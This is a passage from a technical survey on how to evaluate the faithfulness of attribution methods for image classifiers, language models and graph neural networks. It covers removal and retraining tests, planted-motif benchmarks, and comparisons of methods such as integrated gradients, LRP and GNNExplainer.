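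The insertion ranking was much more stable on ResNet50, but this stability is troubling because it comes from testing the network on unfamiliar images. Insertion starts with the original image completely removed, so most of the early images look like nothing in the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each image was by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, images far outside the training data contributed 80 percent of the insertion score, whereas more familiar images contributed most of the deletion score. They argue that insertion mainly favours methods that quickly make the image look normal again.

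They also proved that the problem exists in a linear model, f = w·x + b. Replacing feature i with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so removing the features with the largest wᵢxᵢ first makes the output fall as early as possible. Gradient × input, integrated gradients with a zero reference, occlusion and RISE all give this order, so they are optimal. The plain gradient ranks features by wᵢ alone, so it may not be optimal.

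Their second result is for a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. They state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad then give the best order, but the sign is wrong. The noise averages 1/2, so adding it to feature i raises the expected output by wᵢ/2. To keep the output low for as long as possible, the test has to disturb the features with the smallest weights first, so ranking by the gradient gives the worst order.

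For example, the function f = 2·x1 + x2 outputs 3 at (1, 1). With zero replacement, removing x1 first gives outputs of 1 and 0, which is better than the 2 and 0 from removing x2 first. With the added noise, disturbing x1 first gives expected outputs of 4 and 4.5, while disturbing x2 first gives 3.5 and 4.5. Noise between −1 and 0 would produce the result Picard and his co-authors state, and noise centred on zero would make every order equally good. The correction does not weaken their main point that the replacement value determines which method scores best.

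The researchers wanted a replacement for the removed parts that takes away information without making the image unfamiliar to the network. They found that the usual replacements achieve one of these aims at the expense of the other, and some achieve neither very well. A network can confidently classify an image that consists entirely of the replacement, so the supposedly empty image still contains evidence for a class.

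Filling the gap with a generative model can put back the feature that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful heatmap marks the snow, but the generative model replaces it with more snow and the score does not fall. Picard and colleagues instead used a replacement image that they searched for to bring the activations in the layer before the output as close to zero as possible. This image offered a better compromise than the other replacement values, but that does not show that the resulting ranking of methods is right.

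### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that accuracy can fall sharply just because the altered images differ from those the network was trained on. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed.

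They therefore proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation.

A small artificial problem shows why the retraining matters. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, even though the test was removing useless features, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

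They then ran ROAR on three image collections, removing between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, at every level and on every collection. They also did no better than an edge detector. Averaging the scores from noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help, and it made the gradient and integrated gradients worse. Squaring the scores before averaging them did far better than random, as did VarGrad, which takes their variance. These two variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image.

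The poor results may partly reflect how the researchers ranked the pixels. Squaring the scores, without any averaging, raised all three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring cannot change the order of non-negative scores, so the original rankings probably placed strongly negative scores last. The example of the dark and bright balls showed that a negative gradient can be as important as a positive one.

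Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR evaluates a series of new models, so its results depend more on which features are informative in the dataset than on the original model. For the classifier that recognises birds by the sky and dogs by the bamboo, a faithful heatmap marks the backgrounds. Once these are removed, a new network can learn to recognise the animals instead, and its accuracy may stay high, in which case ROAR would score a correct explanation poorly.

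Hooker and colleagues recognised that redundant features can hide an effect in this way. They suggested removing different amounts and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would appear once all copies of the information were gone. They argued that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence, because the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. ROAR is therefore more useful for confirming that a map contains important features than for rejecting the map.

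The smoothness of the heatmap also affects the result. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs and reported that removing up to 70 percent of the pixels chosen by guided backpropagation or integrated gradients caused no loss of accuracy. Grad-CAM did much better than either, and slightly better than the paper's own method. After its maps were smoothed, the paper's method performed about as well as Grad-CAM.

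Smoothing a map cannot add information about the network, because the calculation uses only the map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and ROAD, a related test that avoids retraining, are both biased towards blurry maps. In photographs, neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a retrained network can often compensate for scattered gaps but not for one large hole. This would explain why smooth maps score better even when they are no more faithful.

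### Keeping the amount of text equal

Removing words from a text leaves broken sentences, which may be as unfamiliar to a language model as a photograph full of holes is to an image classifier. Two measures from 2024, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, hide words at random by setting their vectors to zero, instead of removing a fixed set. Each word i must have a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. Soft-NS, a version of sufficiency, keeps word i with probability sᵢ, and Soft-NC, a version of comprehensiveness, keeps it with probability 1 − sᵢ. Both measures then compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones, relative to the effect of hiding every word.

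Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can do well on these measures simply by giving high scores to many words. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 tokens in the Soft-NS test, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores got the better result, 0.132 against 0.089, because the model saw more of the review.

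Their solution is to raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average probability of keeping a word is a fixed number π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words. For example, two words with scores of 0.81 and 0.09 have an average of 0.45. With α = 1/2, the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, and the average rises to 0.6. The order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

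The researchers applied the corrected tests to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, using five datasets for classification and text generation. Random scores now had the lowest average on the sufficiency test for both models, but on the comprehensiveness test they still outperformed three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. The researchers' own method, Grad-ELLM, performed best on comprehensiveness for both models, but no method was clearly best on sufficiency.

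Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods misrank the most important words. Hiding a word can also change the attention weights on the others. They therefore offer a second version of the test that holds the attention weights at their original values and measures only the loss of the words' content.

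The correction makes the comparison fairer, but a text with some of its word vectors set to zero is still an unusual input. The test also requires every score to work as a probability, so scores cannot represent evidence against an output.

### Optimising the curves directly

If insertion and deletion curves measure faithfulness, optimising them should produce faithful explanations. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this with a method called Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce heatmaps for an unchanged classifier. For each training image, the method draws a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with zero, blur or noise. It then adjusts the second network so that the classifier gives the original class a higher probability. Because k varies, training covers the whole insertion curve.

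Møller and his co-authors present insertion and deletion as equivalent if both use the same replacement. This holds for their deletion formula, which removes the lowest-scoring features first and so passes through the same inputs as insertion, in reverse order. The usual deletion curve removes the highest-scoring features first and passes through different inputs. Strictly speaking, Ra-NEM therefore optimises insertion.

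The researchers trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others, with four classifiers. They measured faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for the gradient. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Ra-NEM took about 4 milliseconds to produce a heatmap, while RISE took almost 13 seconds.

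Ra-NEM also did well on a measure it was not trained on. For ResNet50, replacing 16.8 percent of the input in the order of Ra-NEM's scores changed the predicted class, compared with 24.2 percent for RISE and 31.3 percent for integrated gradients. The researchers also recalculated the difference between the insertion and deletion areas using noise, zero and blur as replacements. On another classifier, ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM stayed ahead of RISE and integrated gradients with all three replacements, although its score ranged from 0.261 to 0.466. This consistent lead is encouraging, but Ra-NEM had been trained with the same three kinds of replacement.

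Training on the curves should produce good results on them, so a good result cannot confirm that the curves measure faithfulness. Optimisation can also find patterns that exploit quirks of the network, as Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks showed. Møller and colleagues report that the maps changed almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights, with a rank correlation of 0.051. But the second network takes the classifier's internal activations as input, and randomising the weights would disrupt those whether or not the original maps were faithful.

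A single ranking may not be able to produce the best curve at every point. It can only if the best set of n features is always part of the best set of n + 1. Suppose feature C adds 1 to the output, while A and B add 3 together but nothing alone. The best single feature to keep is C, but the best pair is A and B. Møller and his co-authors accept that the nesting condition is unrealistic for many models but argue that the method is still reasonable without it. Every heatmap that ranks features in one order has the same limitation.

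### When the measures disagree

Even without noise, sampling or unfamiliar inputs, the standard measures can contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four features, each either present or absent. The output is 20 when all four are present, and adding a feature never lowers it. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using the two highest-scoring features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

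| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on a different measure. A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. Features 2 and 3 alone produce 7, the highest output of the three pairs, so B scores best on sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only 1 and 2, which lowers the output to 1, so C scores best on comprehensiveness.

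Shanklin and his co-authors argue that further testing cannot settle such a disagreement, because the measures check different claims about the model. A list of scores can mean that each feature has a certain effect on its own, that the top features are enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on them. People have to decide which of these an explanation should get right based on how they will use it, because the general requirement of faithfulness does not determine the choice.

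United States law requires lenders that deny credit to send the applicant a notice stating the reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing these reasons. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among these factors. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

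The notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and help the applicant see where it fell short. Both purposes favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The official interpretation of the rules also includes an example comparing the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

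The purpose is less useful for deciding how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 points of the joint effect to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

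Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Both factors would then score zero, and the notice might mention neither.

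## Tests on graphs: removing edges and recovering known structures

An explanation of a graph neural network (GNN) is often a small subgraph. A removal test can delete this subgraph from the graph, or keep it and delete everything else. The results are the two fidelity scores. If P(G) is the probability of the predicted class on the whole graph G, and S is the explanation, then

Fid+ = P(G) − P(G without S),

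Fid− = P(G) − P(S alone).

A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. The two scores are the graph versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text. Many papers count changes in the predicted class instead of measuring changes in probability. Fid+ is then the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed, and Fid− is the share that change when only the explanation is kept.

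In the earlier example of a node with two neighbours, A sends 3, B sends −1, and the probability is 0.88. If the explanation is the edge from A, the probability is 0.27 without that edge and 0.95 with only that edge, so Fid+ is 0.61 and Fid− is −0.07. Some papers take the absolute value of each difference, which turns −0.07 into a small penalty. Without the absolute value, an explanation scores better if it leaves out evidence against the prediction, as GNNExplainer's explanations do.

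If the explanation is the whole graph, Fid− is 0. *BAGEL* (2022) notes that the full input is a faithful explanation and therefore treats size as a separate criterion. Most tests limit the number of edges an explanation may contain.

Papers differ in how they name and report the scores, so readers have to check the formula before they compare results. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) and *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) use "necessity" for what Fid+ measures and "sufficiency" for what Fid− measures. But *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for Fid+. Some papers also report 1 − Fid−, so that higher is better for both scores.

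The two scores can disagree about the same explanation. In the earlier infection problem, one of two sick neighbours is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, because the other can take its place.

### Planted motifs

Researchers can avoid removal by building graphs in which they know what determines the label. Ying and colleagues introduced the most widely used tests of this kind when they presented GNNExplainer. In one, they attached 80 "houses" of five nodes each to a random base graph of 300 nodes. The GNN has to predict whether a node belongs to the base or to a house, and its position if it is in a house. The expected explanation for a node in a house is the rest of that house. In other versions, they attached rings of six nodes or grids of nine nodes to a tree.

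Ying and colleagues scored each method by how well its edge weights separated the motif's edges from the others. GNNExplainer reached an accuracy of 0.925 on the houses and 0.948 on the rings, compared with 0.882 and 0.905 for the gradient method. For several years, researchers used the same graphs to show that their new methods improved on GNNExplainer.

These scores measure faithfulness only if the network uses the whole motif, and *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) argues that it may not. Suppose every graph contains either a house or a ring. A network can classify them all correctly by giving "house" a constant score of 1 and "ring" a score of 3 if there is a ring and 0 otherwise. It then predicts "house" whenever it finds no ring. Deleting the house would not change the prediction, so a faithful method should give the house no credit and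 would therefore fail the test.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises this and several related problems that Faber and his co-authors found:

- **Redundant evidence.** A network may need only part of a motif. A house consists of a square and a triangle, for example, and either part could be enough to recognise it.
- **Trivial answers.** The motif surrounds the node in question, so a method can find it by choosing the nearest nodes, without using the network at all.
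- **Weak or unsuitable networks.** If the network performs poorly, or its architecture makes it process other parts of the graph, a method may miss the motif because the network does not rely on it.

Faber and his co-authors still recommended artificial data, and built three new benchmarks (infection, community and saturation) to avoid these problems. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) accepts the objection and introduces a graph generator with the same aim. Current methods failed in its experiments when the known explanation was a large subgraph. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also lists three main sources of error: the way researchers generate artificial data, the measures, and the final presentation of the explanation.

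One result seems to support testing with planted motifs. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranked methods by motif recovery and by a combined score for necessity and sufficiency. The two rankings had a strong positive correlation on the houses, the rings and a set of molecules. The paper concludes that removal scores can be used to evaluate explanations when the correct ones are unknown. But the correlation was measured on three datasets, two of them with motifs that are easy to find, and may not hold on larger and less regular graphs.

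### PageRank on artificial graphs, gradients on real ones

Amara and colleagues tested whether results on planted motifs carry over to real data. They trained GNNs to classify nodes in five artificial graphs with planted motifs and ten public datasets, which included citations between papers, links between Wikipedia pages and connections between actors. They explained the predictions for 100 test nodes from each, repeated this with five random seeds, and mostly compared explanations made up of 10 edges.

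Their main measure, the characterisation score, combines the two fidelity scores:

2 · Fid+ · (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−).

This is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either part is low. If every explanation in a set is sufficient but only 20 percent are necessary, the score is 2·0.2·1/1.2 = 0.33.

The comparison included two methods that ignore the neural network. One gives the highest scores to the edges closest to the target node. The other, personalised PageRank, scores edges by their importance to random walks that keep restarting at the target node. On the artificial graphs, PageRank recovered the motifs most accurately and had the best characterisation score. The gradient was among the least accurate methods on every artificial graph.

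PageRank gives the same scores for a trained network and a random one, so it would fail the randomisation test. Its success at recovering these motifs shows that the task does not require any information about the network. GNNExplainer's good results in 2019 are therefore weak evidence that it is faithful.

The ranking changed on the real graphs, where the gradient had the highest average characterisation score and PageRank no longer identified the important edges. Gradient-based methods generally did better than perturbation methods. Most methods found sufficient explanations, but only the gradient, occlusion and the distance rule reached a Fid+ above 0.6 in any setting. The distance rule uses nothing but distance, so its result suggests that much of the information these networks use lies close to the target node.

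Amara and colleagues based their overall ranking on an average over four settings. Two of these measured whether the explanation led to the node's true label rather than to the network's prediction, so they test how well the explanation fits the data, not how faithful it is to the model. When the target was the network's prediction and the test kept the chosen edges at full weight, occlusion did best, although it took about 10,000 times as long as the gradient. Some of the networks were poor classifiers, with an accuracy of only 29 percent on the actor graph. When a network was wrong, the gradient was the only method that still explained its predictions well.

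GNNExplainer did by far the best in a separate test on transactions from the online marketplace eBay. The graph had 288,853 nodes, which represented transactions and the accounts, addresses and payment details they shared. About 1.5 percent of the transactions were fraudulent, and Amara and colleagues tested explanations for those that the network had correctly identified. Unlike most other methods' explanations, GNNExplainer's were necessary as well as sufficient. Amara and colleagues attribute its performance to its separate masks for edges and features. Their versions of the gradient and integrated gradients derived edge scores from node scores, so they could not show that an edge mattered for a different reason from the features of the nodes it joined.

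The results also depended on the type of network. On a citation graph, GNNExplainer's explanations were sufficient only for a network with attention, while integrated gradients did much better on a network that sums its messages. A ranking of explanation methods on one kind of GNN may therefore not hold for another.

### Retraining and randomising

Deleting edges can produce graphs unlike any in the training data, such as impossible molecules, so these tests have the same out-of-distribution problem as removal tests on images.

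*GInX-Eval* (2023) adapts ROAR's remove-and-retrain test to graphs by removing the highest-scoring edges and retraining the GNN. Its experiments cover two synthetic datasets, three molecular datasets and one of handwritten digits converted to graphs. They compare the explanation methods with three reference rankings: random scores, the true edge weights, and the true weights reversed, so that an edge with a weight of 1 gets 0. These references show whether the test separates good rankings from bad ones. But like ROAR, the test examines retrained networks instead of the original one.

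*BAGEL* uses a measure called RDT-Fidelity, which keeps the original network. It holds the features in the explanation fixed, gives the others random values, and averages how often the prediction stays the same. Suppose A again sends 3, but B sends −1 or −5 with equal probability. The logit is then 2 or −2, so A preserves the prediction only half the time. Deleting B instead would leave a logit of 3 and make A look sufficient. The RDT-Fidelity score depends on how the random values are chosen, much as the result of an image test depends on the replacement value.

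Two later measures, Robust Fidelity (2024) and F-Fidelity (2025), randomise the removal or fine-tune the network for it. Removing a random part of a subgraph changes the graph less than removing the whole subgraph. For instance, if a test removes each of 10 edges with probability 0.1, it removes one edge on average. The graph then stays closer to the training data, but the test no longer measures what happens when the whole explanation is missing.

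*Zorro* (2021) tested explanations by removal on real graphs, by removal with retraining, and on artificial graphs with known answers. It notes that measures can disagree even on the same real graphs, since an explanation can preserve the original prediction on its own but do badly when the remaining features take random values.

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) train a new GNN with a penalty on its gradients at nodes that the explanation marks as irrelevant. They then test it on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The explanation's score is the relative gain in accuracy over a network trained without the penalty, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.66 counts as 10 percent.

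This score is high when an explanation identifies the real causes of a label, which is useful for scientific discovery. It does not measure faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a network that relies on a misleading pattern would probably score badly.

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Di Mauro and colleagues found that "removing an edge" can mean two things. A test can delete the edge from the graph, so that the network recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours, or it can keep the edge and set its message to zero. Both remove the edge's message, but the remaining messages can differ between the two.

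Suppose a node has three neighbours and averages their messages, 9, 6 and 3. Each message has a weight of 1/3, and the output is 6:

| Message removed | Output if the edge is deleted | Output if the message is silenced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 9 and 6 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, only the message 3 remains. Deleting the other two edges raises its weight in the average to 1, while setting their messages to zero leaves its weight at 1/3, because the average still includes them. The two tests can even give opposite results on whether an edge supports the output. Setting the message 3 to zero lowers the output by 1, but deleting its edge raises the output by 1.5, because 3 is below the average.

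Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two tests always give the same output if the network adds up its messages with fixed weights, as the graph isomorphism network (GIN) does. But in a graph convolutional network (GCN), the weights depend on how many neighbours each node has, and in GATv2, a network with attention, the weights of a node's messages must add up to 1. Deleting an edge in either network therefore changes the weights of other messages.

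The same choice arises when calculating the scores for an explanation method. Di Mauro and colleagues adapted integrated gradients by giving each edge a weight that rises from 0 to 1. In one version, the weight affects the graph before the network calculates its normalisation or attention, and in the other it only scales the finished message. They tested the rankings from both versions with both kinds of removal, removing up to half of the edges in order of their scores and measuring the area between the original output and the new ones.

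The experiment covered 22 combinations of a dataset and a network type. For each combination, 40 networks with two to five layers were trained, and up to 50 graphs were explained per network. Nine combinations used GIN and served as a control. The GIN networks' outputs under the two kinds of removal differed by less than 0.00001, as the proof predicts. Two other combinations had classifiers too poor to be informative, which left 11 for the main comparison.

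In 10 of the 11 combinations, the advantage of one ranking over the other depended on how the test removed edges. In nine of these, each ranking did better under the removal method it was built for. On a GCN that predicts whether molecules cause mutations, for example, the ranking based on deletion led by 0.89 when the test deleted edges but trailed by 0.22 when the test silenced messages. In the tenth, an artificial task, the ranking based on messages did better under both methods, but by very different margins. In the eleventh, the effect of the removal method was too uncertain to establish.

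A higher fidelity score may therefore only mean that the method and the test use the same definition of removal. The right definition depends on the question. Deleting the edge tests what the network would predict if two atoms had no bond, while silencing the message tests what one message contributed to the original calculation.

The evidence for GNNExplainer is weaker. The same ranking got clearly different scores under the two kinds of removal in seven of the 11 combinations. But when Di Mauro and colleagues built one version of GNNExplainer for each kind, each version scored better than the other on its own kind in only four combinations. Rerunning GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave a quite different ranking, and longer optimisation did not reliably fix this, so chance may account for part of the result.

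### GNNExplainer, LRP and gradients on the same networks

Three studies compared GNNExplainer with LRP and gradient methods on the same trained networks, and each ranked the methods differently. LRP came last in a study of link prediction, did poorly in one on cancer tissue, and was among the best at finding artificial gene patterns. The rankings differ partly because the tests measured different things.

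In link prediction, a GNN estimates whether two nodes should have a link, such as an undiscovered interaction between two drugs. Borile, Perotti and Panisson (2023), in *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, compared four methods by inserting and deleting edges in the order of their scores. They scaled the results so that a random order scores 0 and the best possible result is 1. These are the median scores on a GIN for two citation networks, Cora and PubMed, and a network of drugs:

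| Method | Insertion: Cora | Insertion: PubMed | Insertion: drugs | Deletion: Cora | Deletion: PubMed | Deletion: drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Deconvolutional network | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.23 |

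Integrated gradients did best or tied for best throughout. GNNExplainer did better on node features than on edges, with an insertion score of 0.86 on Cora against 0.96 for integrated gradients. LRP was often no better than a random order. Scores varied widely between predicted links. Borile and colleagues warn that GNNExplainer's results depend strongly on its settings.

The network also limited how well any method could score. On Cora, a second kind of GNN predicted links about as well as the GIN, but no method's edge ranking did much better than a random order. This network seemed to rely mostly on node features. If so, a faithful explanation would include few important edges.

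GNNExplainer was useless for networks that predict a link from the cosine similarity of two nodes' vectors. Hiding information can make the nodes more alike, which raises the predicted probability, so GNNExplainer may meet its objective by removing every edge and feature. Cosine similarity also made the explanations from integrated gradients much worse.

Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, turned images of breast tissue into graphs, with cell nuclei as nodes and links between nearby nuclei. A GNN classified the tissue as benign, atypical or malignant. The researchers took the 5 to 50 highest-scoring nuclei in each image and measured properties such as their size and shape. They then calculated how different these properties were between the classes, on the assumption that a good explanation picks out nuclei that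 distinguish them. They also asked three pathologists which properties mattered most and calculated the correlation with the explanations:

| Method | Average difference between classes | Agreement with pathologists (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5.85 | 1.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.80 | 1.14 |
| LRP | 4.44 | −0.87 |
| Random nuclei | 3.00 | −0.86 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positions individually. GNNExplainer found the nuclei that differed most between the classes, while Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists. LRP beat random selection at finding nuclei that differed between the classes, but not on agreement with the pathologists.

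Jaume and colleagues avoided fidelity scores, partly because GNNExplainer is designed to preserve the prediction and so has an advantage on those scores. Their own measures are closer to plausibility, so the study does not show that LRP was less faithful than GNNExplainer.

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, started with artificial networks of 8 to 12 genes. The signal was in a single gene, a central gene and its neighbours (a hub), a connected group (a pathway), or a chain of increasing activity (a cascade). The GNNs classified all the test graphs correctly. The table shows the average share of each method's scores, ignoring signs, that fell on the genes with the signal:

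| Method | Single gene | Hub | Pathway | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

LRP and integrated gradients gave almost identical results and were best at concentrating their scores on the signal. When the task was to find a single gene, however, the gradient ranked the right gene first in every graph, while LRP and integrated gradients did so in 70 percent of graphs. The gradient gave more of its total score to irrelevant genes, but no single irrelevant gene scored high enough to rank first.

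The choice of LRP rule mattered here too. With the epsilon and gamma rules, the highest-scoring gene belonged to the hub, pathway or cascade in every test graph. With the positive-only rule, it belonged to one of these structures in only 60 to 64 percent of the graphs. One likely reason is that this version of the rule ignored negative input values, and the signal was negative in half of the graphs.

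Higgins and colleagues then trained a GNN to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue using the activity of thousands of genes, linked by known interactions between their proteins. They chose four genes with established roles in cancer, including TP53 and BRCA1, and compared the average score in each gene's neighbourhood with the average elsewhere. The ratio was 4.4 to 11.2 for integrated gradients, 2.0 to 2.8 for the gradient, 0.6 to 2.9 for LRP and at most 0.3 for GNNExplainer.

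A few very high scores seem to have produced the large average for integrated gradients. With this method, a gene inside a neighbourhood scored higher than one outside it only 26 to 29 percent of the time. For the gradient, the figure was 56 to 60 percent, the only result better than chance. Higgins and colleagues also found that integrated gradients tended to favour neighbourhoods around genes with many links. They did not test whether the GNN relied on the four cancer genes or their neighbours, so GNNExplainer's low ratio could mean that it missed important genes or that the network was using others.

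## Benchmarks with known answers and with many metrics

Researchers who build their own images know which objects determine the label, so they can decide in advance what a good heatmap should highlight. The network may still rely on something else, as it may with planted motifs in graphs.

### Questions about one object

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 solid shapes on a plain grey surface. The network receives an image and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the heatmap should highlight that sphere. Different questions about the same image can have different targets, so a method can't succeed by always marking the most prominent object.

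The benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, contains 39,761 simple questions of this kind and 100,000 that are more varied, many of which involve counting or comparing objects. The researchers found no single way to define which objects are relevant to the varied questions, so they scored the heatmaps against several alternative definitions.

They measured mass accuracy, which is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls on the target object. They also measured rank accuracy, which is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the object's size in pixels.

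On simple questions that the network answered correctly, LRP had an average mass accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for integrated gradients, 0.60 for SmoothGrad and 0.58 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM and the deconvolutional network were by far the worst. The comparison did not include occlusion, LIME or Shapley values. Samek helped develop LRP.

These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried several versions of each method on the benchmark and reported the highest-scoring one. They did this for every method, but someone explaining an ordinary network has no known answers to tune against. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 with a black reference instead of the average colour, and SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. The best version of LRP used the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, while the epsilon rule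 scored very poorly when they applied it throughout.

The researchers also chose how to combine each pixel's three colour values into one score. The choices that gave the highest mass accuracy squared the values, which can raise mass accuracy without changing the order of the pixels. If a pixel on the object scores 3 and one in the background scores 1, mass accuracy is 0.75. Squaring changes the scores to 9 and 1 and raises mass accuracy to 0.9.

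The success of the positive-only rule is compatible with Sixt's proof that the rule's maps hardly depend on the upper layers. The network combines the question with the image features partway through, so the question affects all later activations. Because the rule uses those activations, it could find the right object even if its maps for "metal" and "rubber" were the same. CLEVR-XAI does not test whether they are, because it only uses maps for the answer the network gave.

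The network almost certainly relied on the objects, because it answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly and the grey surface carries no information about the objects' attributes. To check that it relied on the target in particular, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, since only the object shows its colour. The accuracy of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02 on these questions. This suggests that the network treats all simple questions in a similar way, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the heatmaps under test. Changing the objects and observing the answer would test the network directly.

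### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) made such a direct test possible in *FunnyBirds* by generating images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They can remove a part from an image and measure how far the logit falls. Removing a part usually produces an image unfamiliar to the network, but they also trained the networks on birds with missing parts.

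They scored each method on three criteria. Completeness is high if the parts marked as important are enough for the classification, if removing them changes it, and if the explanation leaves out irrelevant parts. Correctness compares the ranking of the parts with the effect of removing each one. Contrastivity is high if explanations for different classes highlight the parts that belong to each class. The table shows the average of the three, from 0 to 1:

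| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| LRP variant for transformers | – | – | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Integrated gradients did well on all three networks, while the performance of Grad-CAM and RISE depended strongly on the network. Retraining a network changed the average by up to 0.039, so small differences mean little.

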